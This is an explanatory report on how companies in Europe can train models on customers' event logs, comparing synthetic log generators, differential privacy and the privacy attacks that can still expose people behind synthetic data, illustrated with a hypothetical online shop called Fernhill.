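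Privacy law kept Meta's tool off European computers, but in the United States a security failure ended the recording. After months of protest from staff, including a petition signed by more than 1,800 employees, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta stopped the recording in June 2026, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Meta says that participation would be optional if it restarted the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). It has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

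Other companies do monitor people in Europe who work on AI. On 27 October, noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, a platform where the data company Scale AI hires freelancers to help train AI systems. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the complaints challenge the platform's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI rejects the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found a breach. The complaints are about monitoring workers, which is different from training a model on their clicks.

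### Which firms do the rules restrict most?

There is reasonable evidence that European firms hold less data, but much weaker evidence that their models are worse. The travel study found no significant loss of accuracy, and the other studies didn't measure models.

There is better evidence that smaller firms carry more of the burden. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms, although their sample excludes multinational companies. This is partly because some costs hardly depend on a firm's size. If legal advice, assessments and consent software cost €150,000 a year, that would be about 0.2% of Fernhill's revenue, but 5% for a shop with €3 million in revenue. Regulators notice small firms too. A quarter of the 1,730 published GDPR fines that the researchers collected were under €2,000.

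A firm's dependence on other companies' websites may matter even more than its size. Aridor and colleagues conclude that firms like the one they studied are at a disadvantage against technology giants that collect data from their own users. They also cite two studies in which the market for web trackers became more concentrated after the GDPR, which benefited Google and Facebook.

Large companies have still faced limits on training on user data. Meta and LinkedIn waited a year or more to do in Europe what they were already doing or planning elsewhere, and they had to let Europeans object. Meta never put its recording tool on European staff's computers. The Council's proposed Article 88bis would make such training easier to justify for companies of every size, but the companies with the most users would have the most data to use under it.

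Start-ups that have no users of their own probably have the most to lose. Suppose a start-up supplies recommendation software to 50 small shops. California's vendor rules generally let it use patterns from each shop's log to improve its product for all 50. In Europe, it would need its own legal basis for each log and would have to make sure that thousands of shoppers who have never heard of it learn about the training and can object.

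## How are synthetic event logs made?

A synthetic event log has the same kinds of rows as a real one, but a program made them up. Developers can write the rules for such a log by hand, fit a model to published totals, or train a generator on a real log. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, explains that using real data makes the result much more faithful and useful. But the result might then reveal something about the people in the original. The guide calls the belief that synthetic data are automatically private a common and dangerous misconception.

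### Rules and simulators written by hand

The simplest generator is a list of rules. Fernhill might decide that 30% of visits start with a search, that customers view between one and six products, and that 4% of visits end in a purchase. A program then draws random numbers and writes as many sessions as Fernhill wants.

*Generating Diverse Synthetic Datasets for Evaluation of Real-life Recommender Systems* (Malenšek, Škrlj and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool for generating synthetic data. The user chooses how common each value is, which columns are correlated, and how much noise to add. The main advantage is that the developer knows the right answer in advance. For *Reproducibility in Event-Log Research*, Khan, Parkinson and Roopak (2026) used a generator with seven settings to make more than 12,000 security logs in which they knew exactly which events belonged to the same activity.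 Real logs rarely include that information.

A simulator models the customers and the shop separately. Each artificial customer has a budget and tastes that affect what she clicks, and her clicks affect what the shop shows her next. In *Synthetic Data and Simulators for Recommendation Systems*, Lesnikowski, de Souza Pereira Moreira and colleagues (2021) consider RecSim and RecoGym promising frameworks for this. Developers set the customers' true tastes, so they can measure how much the shop's recommendations distort the log, which most public datasets don't allow. Lesnikowski and colleagues also suggest giving some customers unrealistic budgets or browsing times to make the training data more varied, an approach that has worked in robotics.

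A hand-written log contains only the behaviour its author thought of. If no rule sends customers back to the first kettle after they look at a second, nobody in the log will go back. Such a log is useful for testing Fernhill's software, but a purchase model trained on it would mostly learn Fernhill's assumptions.

Realistic data is hard to make without seeing any real records. In *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data*, Tammisto, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to do this for government services. They analysed 75 publications, and none of the nine closest approaches met all their requirements. Most methods needed direct access to real data. The researchers also wanted data that would change over time as real records do, because a fixed test set becomes less useful as it ages.

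### Sessions from published totals

For privacy reasons, VideoLectures.NET, a website of recorded lectures, could not publish its users' clickstreams. But the organisers of a 2011 research competition released counts of how often one lecture directly followed another and how often two lectures appeared in the same clickstream. *Synthetic sequence generator for recommender systems* (Antulov-Fantulin, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2012) used these counts to generate 20,000 artificial clickstreams.

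Their generator picks a first item and then chooses each next item with a probability proportional to a product:

(times the candidate directly followed the current item) × (times it shared a clickstream with each earlier item)

The generator multiplies one factor for each earlier item it remembers. Suppose a Fernhill customer has viewed a coffee machine and then a kettle. After that kettle, 40 people viewed a second kettle and 20 viewed a descaler, so based on the first kettle alone, the second kettle seems twice as likely as the descaler. But the second kettle appeared in the same session as the coffee machine 5 times, while the descaler did 30 times. The products are 40 × 5 = 200 for the second kettle and 20 × 30 = 600 for the descaler, which gives the descaler a 600 in 800, or 75%, chance.

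Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues tested the method on music ratings from 10,000 Yahoo users. They generated a million synthetic sequences and compared the 100 items most likely to come next with those in the real sequences. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. For items that appeared anywhere in the same sequence, it was 0.73. With only 10,000 synthetic sequences, the figures fell to 0.57 and 0.45.

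This approach assumes that the totals are safe to publish, although a count of one describes a single person's visit. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues suggest removing small counts and letting the generator occasionally jump to a random item, so that an unusual sequence doesn't prove that a real user produced it. Both are sensible, but neither sets a limit on what someone could learn about a user.

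### Transition tables

Fernhill has its own log, so it can count the transitions itself. In a transition table, each row is a current event and each column is a possible next event. To produce a session, a program:

1. draws a first event according to how often real sessions start with it;
2. finds that event's row and draws the next event in proportion to the counts;
3. repeats the second step until it draws "leave".

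The next event depends only on the current one, so the table loses long-range patterns. A synthetic customer who has viewed ten kettles is as likely to leave as one who has viewed a single kettle. Fernhill could use the last two products as the current state, but with 10,000 products, the table would grow from 100 million cells to an unmanageable trillion.

The table doesn't contain timing either. Fernhill could sample the time between two events from the times it recorded for the same transition, but a synthetic customer who spent three minutes on one page would then be no more likely to read the next page slowly. The table also keeps rare transitions, even those that only one customer ever made, so synthetic sessions can copy parts of that customer's history.

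*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, uses a related method with slightly more memory. The researchers used 1.2 billion interactions on a marketplace where people sell to each other to work out which items tend to go together, and linked those items in a network. Their program generates a history by moving from item to item along the links, and each step depends on the current item and the one before it. The method ignores where items appeared on the screen and the order in which people saw them, because these partly reflect the site's design.

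That makes sense for learning people's general tastes, but it would be a loss if Fernhill wanted to predict when someone will buy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards popular items may remain. They also argue that the method protects privacy because the links combine many users' behaviour. This argument is good when a link is common but weak when it comes from only a few people.

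### Neural sequence models

A neural sequence model can use more of the session. It turns each event into a list of numbers, processes the events in order, and estimates a probability for every possible next event. It learns from real sessions in the same way as Fernhill's purchase model, but predicts each next event instead of only the purchase. To generate a session, the developer gives the model a start marker, draws an event from its probabilities, adds that event to the session, and runs the model again. She repeats this until she draws an end marker.

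If a user has searched for "quiet kettle", viewed kettle-4471 and pressed the back button, a table of single events would use only the back-button press to predict the next event. A neural model can also use the search, so it can give another kettle a high probability.

Developers still usually cap how many events the model can process at once. If a customer replaces her kettle every four years, her previous kettle purchase may fall outside that cap. Errors can also build up, since each event the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. To reproduce timing, the model needs a separate output for the gap between events. If that output gives only a typical gap, the synthetic log won't distinguish a five-second pause from a break for dinner. Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce because the model has few examples to learn from, and it may fail to pick up the pattern or memorise the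 examples.

Some methods replace only part of a real history. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation for Recommendation Systems* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that replaces the items that contribute least to a user's apparent tastes with artificial choices. Users can set how many items to replace and how similar the replacements may be. If a customer with 50 products in her history asks the system to replace ten, the other 40 are still real. In the earlier illustration, three known products were usually enough to single someone out.

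### Fine-tuned language models

A developer can also write each session as text and fine-tune a language model on that text. The kettle session might begin "Phone, German. Search: quiet kettle. After 55 seconds, view kettle-4471." The model learns to predict the next piece of text. The developer then gives it an opening such as "Phone, German", the model generates the rest, and the developer converts the result back into rows. A program rejects sessions that contain products Fernhill doesn't sell or timestamps that are out of order.

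A language model has learned something about kettles and descalers from its earlier training, so it may handle a new product better than a model that has seen only product codes. It can also write search phrases. But its simulated shoppers may behave like those in written descriptions of shopping, with a clear goal and few accidental clicks. It generates times as strings of digits, which makes it hard to produce realistic gaps between events. It may also replace rare habits with more typical ones. Ponomareva and colleagues note that generated text tends to become less coherent as it gets longer, which would affect a year's history more than a single visit.

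Developers can also have an AI agent re-enact real sessions on a copy of the shop, as Lu and colleagues do.

### What differential privacy promises

None of these generators automatically limits how much one customer can affect the synthetic log. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding random noise during the process. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give a thorough introduction to the theory. A procedure M is differentially private if

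Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two logs that are identical except that one includes a particular customer's data. S is any set of possible results. The rule must hold for every such pair, whichever log includes the customer. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the main limit, and the example below sets it to zero.

Epsilon (ε) controls how much more likely a result can become because of one customer. It also limits what an observer can learn from that result. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain customer is in the log:

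| Epsilon | A result can become at most this many times as likely | The observer's 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below one as strong and values below ten as reasonable. The last row shows that the formal guarantee at ten is very weak. The main argument for such values is that the limit holds even against an attacker who has everyone else's data, and real attackers usually have much less. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore also recommend testing synthetic data against realistic attacks.

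### A private transition table

Suppose Fernhill takes a sample of its log and counts what people do after viewing a product. In 600 cases they view another product, in 300 they add something to the cart, and in 100 they leave.

Before counting, Fernhill has to cap each customer's contribution, because otherwise one very active customer could change the counts by hundreds. It keeps at most 10 transitions per customer across the whole table, chosen at random, and the counts above include only these. Adding or removing one customer now changes the counts by at most 10 in total.

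Fernhill then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, in which values near zero are the most likely and large ones are increasingly rare. The scale of the noise is the cap divided by epsilon. At epsilon 1 the scale is 10, so the noise raises or lowers a count by 10 on average. Changing a count by one then makes any given noisy value at most e^(1/10) times as likely. A customer can cause at most ten such changes, for a combined factor of at most e^(10/10), or e, which is the limit for epsilon 1.

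| After "view" | True count | Noise | Noisy count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another view | 600 | +9 | 609 | 0.605 |
| Cart | 300 | −8 | 292 | 0.290 |
| Leave | 100 | +6 | 106 | 0.105 |

The noisy counts add up to 1,007. Dividing each count by this total gives probabilities close to the true values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To generate a session that starts with a view, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.605 means another view, one from 0.605 to 0.895 means the cart, and a higher one means the customer leaves. If the first two draws are 0.41 and 0.72, the session so far is view, view, cart. The program then uses the row for "cart", where checkout has a probability of, say, 0.5 and covers the numbers below 0.5. If the next draw is 0.33, the customer checks out, and the finished session is view, view, cart, checkout.

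Suppose that only three people went from a product to the page about returning faulty goods. There is a 37% chance that the noise reduces this count to zero or below and the transition disappears. Fernhill also has to add noise to transitions that never happened, because otherwise a positive count would prove that somebody had made that transition. Each of these has a 50% chance of a positive count. Someone looking at a small noisy count therefore can't tell whether the transition is real.

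Fernhill could ignore noisy counts below a threshold. In a table with 100 million pairs of products, almost all of them empty, a threshold of 50 would keep about 337,000 transitions that nobody made. A threshold of 180 would keep fewer than one on average, but it would also remove most real transitions that customers made fewer than 180 times. A private table is therefore much easier to make for types of event or broad product categories than for individual products.

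Raising the cap to 100 would preserve more of frequent customers' activity, but it would also raise the noise scale to 100, as large as the count for leaving. Lowering the cap reduces the noise but makes a customer with 200 transitions count no more than one with a few.

### Why later uses stay private

Once Fernhill has a noisy table, it can generate a million sessions from it, train ten models on them and publish everything without weakening the guarantee. Researchers call this property post-processing. If a table is at most e times as likely with a customer's data as without, the same is true of anything Fernhill computes from the table alone, because her data can affect those results only through the table.

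The guarantee covers only computations that don't use the real log again. If Fernhill compares the synthetic sessions with the real ones and discards the synthetic ones that look wrong, it has used its customers' data again. That check needs its own noise, and its epsilon adds to the first. The same applies if Fernhill counts how often real sessions start with a search.

### One event or a whole customer

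The example above protects everything a customer contributes, but Fernhill could instead protect single transitions. Adding or removing one transition changes one count by one, so at epsilon 1 the noise would have a scale of only 1, and a count of three would often survive.

But the guarantee would then hide only whether a customer made one particular transition. If she looks at bath rails every day for a month, hiding one of those views does little to hide that she wants one. For ten of her transitions together, the effective epsilon is 10. With no cap, a customer who makes 360 transitions a year would have an effective epsilon of 360, which is no practical protection.

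Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting whole users where possible. In their example, a person mentions her bank account number in several conversations with a banking assistant. A model could learn the number from the repetition even if the method protected each conversation. In practice, companies usually protect accounts, and one person can have several. If the epsilon is 1 per account, someone with two accounts has an effective epsilon of 2. An epsilon is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also states whether it protects conversations, accounts or people.

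### Adding noise during training

With a neural model, Fernhill's developer adds the noise during training, because the model has no table of counts to add it to. At each step, she calculates how each customer's data would change the model's weights. She shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, which serves the same purpose as the cap of 10 transitions, and adds noise to the total before updating the model. Software tracks the epsilon across all the steps. Because of the post-processing property, the guarantee also covers every session the finished model generates.

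This makes training much slower and requires a lot of data. Ponomareva and colleagues say the best methods for language models typically need at least tens of thousands of users, so Fernhill would have enough but a small shop might not. They also report that private synthetic text tends to be shorter than the real text, so private synthetic sessions may end too early. For a language model, the guarantee covers Fernhill's log but not the text another company originally used to train the model.

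### Private browsing histories from Chrome

Google researchers Dick, Epasto and colleagues (2025) generated private sequences on a much larger scale in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*. They worked with a Chrome browser feature that chooses each user's five main interests every week from a list of 469, such as news or cookery. They wanted to let outside researchers, without giving them real histories, study how easily this feature could identify people.

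A single week has more than 100 billion possible sets of five topics, too many to tally individually. The researchers instead used about 329,000 simpler statistics on how often two topics appear together in one week and how often one topic follows another the next week. They computed these from two weeks of data on more than 100 million users and added noise. Their epsilon was log 3, or about 1.1, which means that, apart from a tiny delta, any result is at most three times as likely with a given user's data as without it. This protects a user's whole record for the two weeks, which is naturally capped at five topics a week.

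The researchers then fitted a model with 500 types of user. To produce a history, the model picks a type at random and draws topics for each week from that type's probabilities. Nearly all the statistics it produced were within 0.1 percentage points of their targets. It also roughly reproduced the number of different topics people have over four weeks, which the researchers had not given it, with a correlation of 89%.

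Dick and colleagues assume that people's habits change little from week to week, and the statistics stayed almost the same in a later period. A shop's log changes more with the seasons. Fernhill's task would also be much harder, because it has a million users instead of more than 100 million, and 10,000 products instead of 469 topics.

### Apple's comparison on users' devices

Apple uses a method that doesn't require it to collect the real data at all. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple explains how it makes synthetic emails for improving features such as email summaries:

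1. A language model writes many emails on different topics without using anyone's messages. One might be "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. Apple turns each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic, language and length. It sends these to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
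4. The device sends back a noisy signal about its choice. Apple can work out which synthetic emails were popular overall, but not which one a particular device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular emails for training or testing, or writes variations on them for another round. If the tennis email does well, the next round might include one about soccer.

Apple was using the method in test versions of its software when it published this description. The description doesn't give an epsilon, so outsiders can't use it to judge how strong the privacy guarantee is. Each device's signal includes noise, so Apple needs signals from many devices to identify the popular choices. The method also can't discover a topic that no synthetic email resembles.

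A shopping app could do something similar by having each phone pick the synthetic session most like its owner's recent visits. As with federated learning, the company might still need consent under the EU's cookie rule.

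## How well do models trained on synthetic events perform?

In the tests closest to Fernhill's project, models trained on synthetic shopping sessions did about as well as models trained on real ones, but those tests were too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Models trained on synthetic data have done much worse in fraud detection, and differential privacy usually reduces accuracy further.

### The standard comparison

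To test a synthetic log, a developer trains one model on real sessions and an otherwise identical model on synthetic sessions. She then tests both on the same real sessions, none of which she used to build either model or the generator. Researchers call the two setups "train on real, test on real" and "train on synthetic, test on real".

Fernhill might set aside its November sessions for the test. It would train one model on real sessions from August to October, and another on a synthetic log made from those same sessions. Suppose the product a customer bought is among the first ten suggestions 30% of the time with the real log and 28% with the synthetic one. Using the synthetic log would then lower that rate by two percentage points, but it would still be higher than the 24% reached with anonymous totals in the earlier example.

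Other tests measure how closely the synthetic log resembles the real one, for instance by comparing how often each action occurs. These tests can find faults, but a bad log can pass them. Lu and colleagues give the example of a log in which every "detail, add" becomes "add, detail". Each action is as frequent as before, but customers now put products in the cart before looking at them. An exact copy of the real log would also pass, but it would not protect the privacy of anyone recorded in it.

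### How SimTrace re-enacts a session

SimTrace, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, starts by choosing which real sessions to imitate. A program sorts them by whether the customer only browsed, abandoned a cart or checked out. It then takes one session from each group in turn, choosing the one that adds the most new products. The selected set is small and varied, but it doesn't reflect how common each outcome is. If 4% of Fernhill's visits end in a purchase, about a third of the selected sessions would still end in one.

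After the hashing described earlier, an AI coding agent explores the shop's website and builds a working copy with invented product names, descriptions and pictures. One check compares screenshots of the two sites, and another replays real sessions to make sure the copy supports the same actions. Each copy took three to four hours to build and cost $60 to $64 in AI fees.

Another AI agent then re-enacts each session on the copy, guided by the real sequence of actions and by the intent and persona inferred from it. The agent fills in steps that the log leaves out. For example, if the log records only the search "quiet kettle", the agent must find the search box, type the words and submit them. Before each action, the system checks that the page allows it, that it fits the real session, and that a real shopper could plausibly do it. If an action fails, the agent tries another. Lu and colleagues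 produced 1,513 sessions this way, across five shops and four languages.

### Do AI agents behave like shoppers?

Synthetic sessions resemble real ones much more closely when the agent has a real session to follow. Lu and colleagues generated 200 sessions with each of several methods and counted the changes needed to turn each synthetic sequence of actions into the matching real one. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, a language model given only a persona scored 0.67, and SimTrace scored 0.18. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because SimTrace's agent has the real sequence as a guide.

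SimTrace did best on seven of eight measures of resemblance, although only two of those leads were statistically significant against every alternative. It did less well on variety, with sessions that covered 8.5% fewer products than the real ones.

*Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) describes newer projects that train the simulators on real sessions instead of relying on prompts. This may produce better simulated shoppers, but it again requires a log of real sessions.

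### Purchase prediction and recommendation

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to predict from a session's earlier events whether the session would end in a purchase. They used 739 examples in each condition and tested both models on 500 real sessions. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model found.

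For recommendation, two existing systems, RAIN and DIMO, were trained on 357 sessions and tested on whether the next product was among their first five or ten suggestions.

| Test | Trained on real | Trained on synthetic | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase prediction, F1 | 64.36 | 65.52 | +1.16 | −3.00 to +5.00 |
| RAIN, first five | 21.25% | 20.85% | −0.40 | −3.20 to +2.27 |
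| RAIN, first ten | 26.71% | 29.12% | +2.41 | −0.71 to +5.40 |
| DIMO, first five | 31.83% | 30.27% | −1.56 | −5.05 to +2.28 |
| DIMO, first ten | 39.86% | 40.46% | +0.60 | −2.83 to +3.95 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to show that the two kinds of data are equally good. The purchase result is compatible with synthetic data being anywhere from three points worse to five points better. For DIMO's first five suggestions, the interval includes a loss of about a sixth of the real-data score.

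To show that synthetic data are good enough, Fernhill would have to decide beforehand how much loss it could accept, say two points, and then show that the whole interval stays within that limit. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as much test data, so Fernhill would need about 2,000 test sessions instead of 500.

The purchase scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because F1 depends on how common purchases are. If half of the test sessions ended in a purchase, a model that always predicted a purchase would score 66.7, slightly better than either trained model. If only 4% of sessions did, the same model would score 7.7.

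The recommendation test was much easier than Fernhill's task. Lu and colleagues dropped products that appeared fewer than five times, which left 110 products in the training sessions and 40 in the test. Fernhill has 10,000 products, and a synthetic log is most likely to fail on the ones that are rarely bought.

Each synthetic session in these tests re-enacted one real session in the comparison group. The experiment therefore tested whether re-enactment preserves useful information, not whether SimTrace can turn a small log into a large one.

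### Predicting the next click

A harder task is predicting a shopper's exact next action, including which button or link she uses. Lu and colleagues tested this on OPeRA, the dataset from a user study of 52 Amazon shoppers. They trained a language model on 50 OPeRA sessions, on SimTrace sessions, or on both.

Training on the synthetic sessions alone improved on the untrained model by 12 to 21 percentage points, depending on the measure, but training on the 50 real sessions worked better. Training on both worked best, scoring 1.5 to 8.5 points higher than training on the real sessions alone.

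Lu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences between websites. Shoppers on the site used to generate the synthetic data click the search button before typing, but shoppers on the test site type first, so the model learned the wrong order. The synthetic sessions also lacked actions such as flicking through product photos, because the original logs mostly recorded actions that opened a new page. Generating the synthetic sessions on a copy of the test site might have narrowed the gap, so this result doesn't show that synthetic sessions are always inferior to real ones.

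The synthetic sessions helped most with less common actions. In 40 test cases, the shopper clicked a particular search suggestion. The model trained only on real sessions got none of these right, and the model trained on real and synthetic sessions got 22. The experiment doesn't show whether another 50 real sessions would have helped more.

Mixing real and synthetic data can also lower performance. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to detect attacks in network traffic logs. It scored an F1 of 0.97 when trained on real data, 0.96 when trained on synthetic data and 0.87 when trained on a mixture. Fernhill should therefore test the mixture it plans to use, even if the synthetic log does well by itself.

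Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SimTrace doesn't fully solve the problem of a new shop with no visitors, because it starts from real logs. The shop could borrow synthetic sessions from a similar one, but the OPeRA result suggests they would be less useful than its own data.

### Can synthetic histories beat real ones?

The Meta study by Zhang and colleagues, which generated histories from a network of related items, reports a much stronger result. The researchers trained four standard recommenders on synthetic or real histories and tested them on real ones. All four did better when trained on synthetic histories. For one of them, SASRec, synthetic training raised the share of correct items found among the first 100 suggestions by 130%.

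One reason may be that the network filters out some effects of the site's design. It also pools many people's choices, so a synthetic history can combine products that few people looked at together.

But the comparison probably favoured the synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues removed items from the real histories if the synthetic ones didn't include them, which may have left gaps in the real histories. They also tested only on items in both training sets, so items missing from the synthetic data couldn't lower its score.

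The study's other main finding is that language models improve predictably with more synthetic histories. For user histories, it measured this improvement on other synthetic histories, which is weaker evidence about real shoppers. When the researchers trained models repeatedly on a small set of histories, results on new histories started to get worse after about 16 passes.

### Fraud detection

Models trained on synthetic data have done much worse at detecting fraud. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators on a public set of online card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The table gives the AUC of a fraud model trained on each version of the data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also gives a score for how badly each generator reproduced the timing of payments and how often they triggered common fraud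 rules. A score of 1 means the synthetic data differ from the real data no more than two random halves of the real data differ from each other.

| Training data | AUC on real payments | Error in timing and rule triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Real payments | 0.903 | 1 |
| TVAE | 0.806 | 24.4 |
| CTGAN | 0.798 | 32.2 |
| TabularARGN | 0.681 | 36.3 |
| GaussianCopula | 0.523 | 39.0 |

A thief may test a stolen card with several small payments within minutes, and a gang may use many accounts on one device. These generators create each row separately, so they mostly lose such patterns. With its default settings, one of these generators, TVAE, produced fraud in only about 0.03% of rows, or roughly 140 cases in a log that should have had 16,500. Sajja corrected this before the comparison by specifying how many fraudulent rows to generate.

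Both columns of the table rank the generators in the same order, which suggests that the standard comparison does predict whether a generator preserves behaviour. Sajja argues that it doesn't, and the main counterexample is CTGAN, which has the second-best AUC but was worst at reproducing shared devices. The device test used a different dataset, so it is weak evidence against the standard comparison.

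No generator could have produced realistic bursts in the timing test, because Sajja didn't let the generators see which card made each payment and afterwards assigned the synthetic payments to cards at random. The results are a good reason not to treat an event log as a table of unrelated rows, but a model that generates whole sequences might do better.

*Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that AUC fell by about 20% when a fraud model was trained on synthetic instead of real transactions. The method also shrank the dataset to about a tenth of its original size, so having fewer examples may explain part of the drop.

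### What privacy protection costs

SimTrace and the generators in Sajja's test have no differential privacy guarantee, and adding one usually makes the data less useful. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that an epsilon of one or less often gives very low-quality synthetic data, sometimes too poor to use.

The clearest figures for event logs come from models that developers train directly with noise, without making a synthetic log. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) measured the cost on logs from the advertising company Criteo. The percentages are increases in ranking error, which is one minus AUC, compared with a model trained without noise:

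| Epsilon | At most 1 example per user | At most 10 examples per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 13.9% |

Raising the cap on examples per user made the results worse because it required more noise. The losses in AUC are moderate. The click model in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) had a ranking error (1 − AUC) of 0.194 without noise, so a 12.4% increase in that error would lower AUC from 0.806 to 0.782.

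The loss of accuracy also depends on the model and the customer. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) compared four recommenders on film ratings and Yelp reviews. At an epsilon of about 1, the best one lost less than 10% of its accuracy. Two others lost more, especially for users with unusual tastes, and the fourth did very badly for groups with little data. The average loss can therefore hide a large loss for the customers who differ most from the rest.

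With synthetic tables, the choice of generator can affect model performance more than epsilon does. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) tested several generators at epsilons of 0.2, 1 and 5. On an income dataset, models trained on one generator's output scored 0.39 to 0.42 across these epsilons, while models trained on another's scored 0.74 to 0.77. These tables are much simpler than a clickstream.

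If Fernhill needs only one purchase model, it would probably do better to train that model with noise than to make a private synthetic log first. A synthetic log has to reproduce many patterns the model doesn't use, and noise affects them all. The log makes more sense if Fernhill wants to share it or use it for several projects.

Replacing only part of each history also reduces accuracy, even without differential privacy. Liu and colleagues replaced a fifth of the items in three datasets with fairly similar ones. One recommender then found 8% fewer of the right items on clothing data and 31% fewer on data about places people visited. When they replaced four-fifths of the items with much less similar ones, it found 92% fewer on the places data.

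### Rare events

Noise and thresholds can remove rare behaviour from a log, as in the private transition table. *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (Wangelik, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that can delete the whole log if most sequences are unusual.

Wangelik and colleagues avoid the threshold by training generators with noise, and report more useful results for the same epsilon. But no method can entirely eliminate the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

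A developer can add rare events by hand instead. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) notes that simulators can produce extra examples of uncommon money-laundering schemes, and even schemes that nobody has seen yet. Fernhill could use such examples to check that its fraud system reacts to a known trick, but this wouldn't show that the system catches real fraud. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) tests fraud rules on artificial changes in the data, and states that such evidence doesn't establish how the rules perform on real transactions.

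### Testing software and prototyping

Synthetic logs work well when the answer doesn't depend on how real customers behave. Fernhill can use one to check that its database can handle a busy day, or to build its training software before it has permission to use the real log. Real clicks would also have added little to a study by Malenšek and colleagues, who used more than 2,000 artificial datasets, each with a million rows, to test programs that estimate how many different values a column contains. They found that common methods sometimes miscount small sets, such as the days of the week, and developed a fix.

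### Changes in behaviour

A generator trained on last year's log reproduces how customers behaved last year. If electricity prices then jump and Fernhill's customers start buying insulated kettles, the synthetic log won't reflect the change, and a test on real sessions from last year won't reveal the problem. Fernhill should therefore test on later sessions, as Sajja did by holding back the most recent fifth of the payments, and test again as new sessions arrive.

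SimTrace can handle some changes to a website, such as a moved button, because its agent can look for another way to do what the original customer did. Testing a redesign is harder. Fernhill wants to know whether the new page changes what customers do, but an agent that follows old sessions will tend to repeat the old choices. An agent with only a persona is freer to respond to the new page, but such agents behaved least like real customers in Lu and colleagues' tests.

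## Can a synthetic event log still expose the people behind it?

A synthetic event log can still expose people if its generator was trained on real customers' records. The generator can reproduce what an unusual customer did, and attackers in experiments have worked out whose records a generator was trained on and sometimes what those records contained. Most of these experiments used tables with one row per person, so it is still largely unknown how often this would happen with a shop's event log.

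### How a generator gives someone away

A generator mostly learns patterns that many customers share, but it may also repeat one person's records. Suppose only one Fernhill customer ever searched for "seat for after hip operation" and then viewed a bath rail and a book stand. A language model fine-tuned on the log may learn that sequence and repeat it whenever a session starts with a similar search. Someone who knows about the customer's operation could recognise the session and see what else she looked at.

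Stopping training when a model does best on new data, as developers usually do, doesn't prevent it from memorising people. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which memorisation of unusual examples began early and peaked at that point.

A synthetic dataset can expose someone by copying a single value. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) trained CTGAN, one of the generators from the fraud tests, on US census records in which only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when that person's record was in the training data, and in none when it wasn't. An attacker could therefore tell whether the person was in the data by searching for that value. In an event log, a product that only one customer bought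 could reveal her presence in the same way.

### Matching attacks to the regulators' three risks

The EDPB's three criteria for anonymous data, described earlier, guard against singling out, linkability and inference, and the UK's regulator looks for the same three risks. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, match each risk to a type of attack that researchers can run. Applied to Fernhill's log, the attacks would work like this:

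| Risk | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing | Compares the generator's output, or its privacy scores, with and without one customer's history |
| Linkability | Membership inference | Takes a history he already knows, perhaps from a customer's reviews, and tests whether the generator learned from it |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Knows that she bought a kettle and a descaler, and uses the synthetic log to predict whether she also bought a bath rail |
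| All three | Reconstruction | Rebuilds her whole session |

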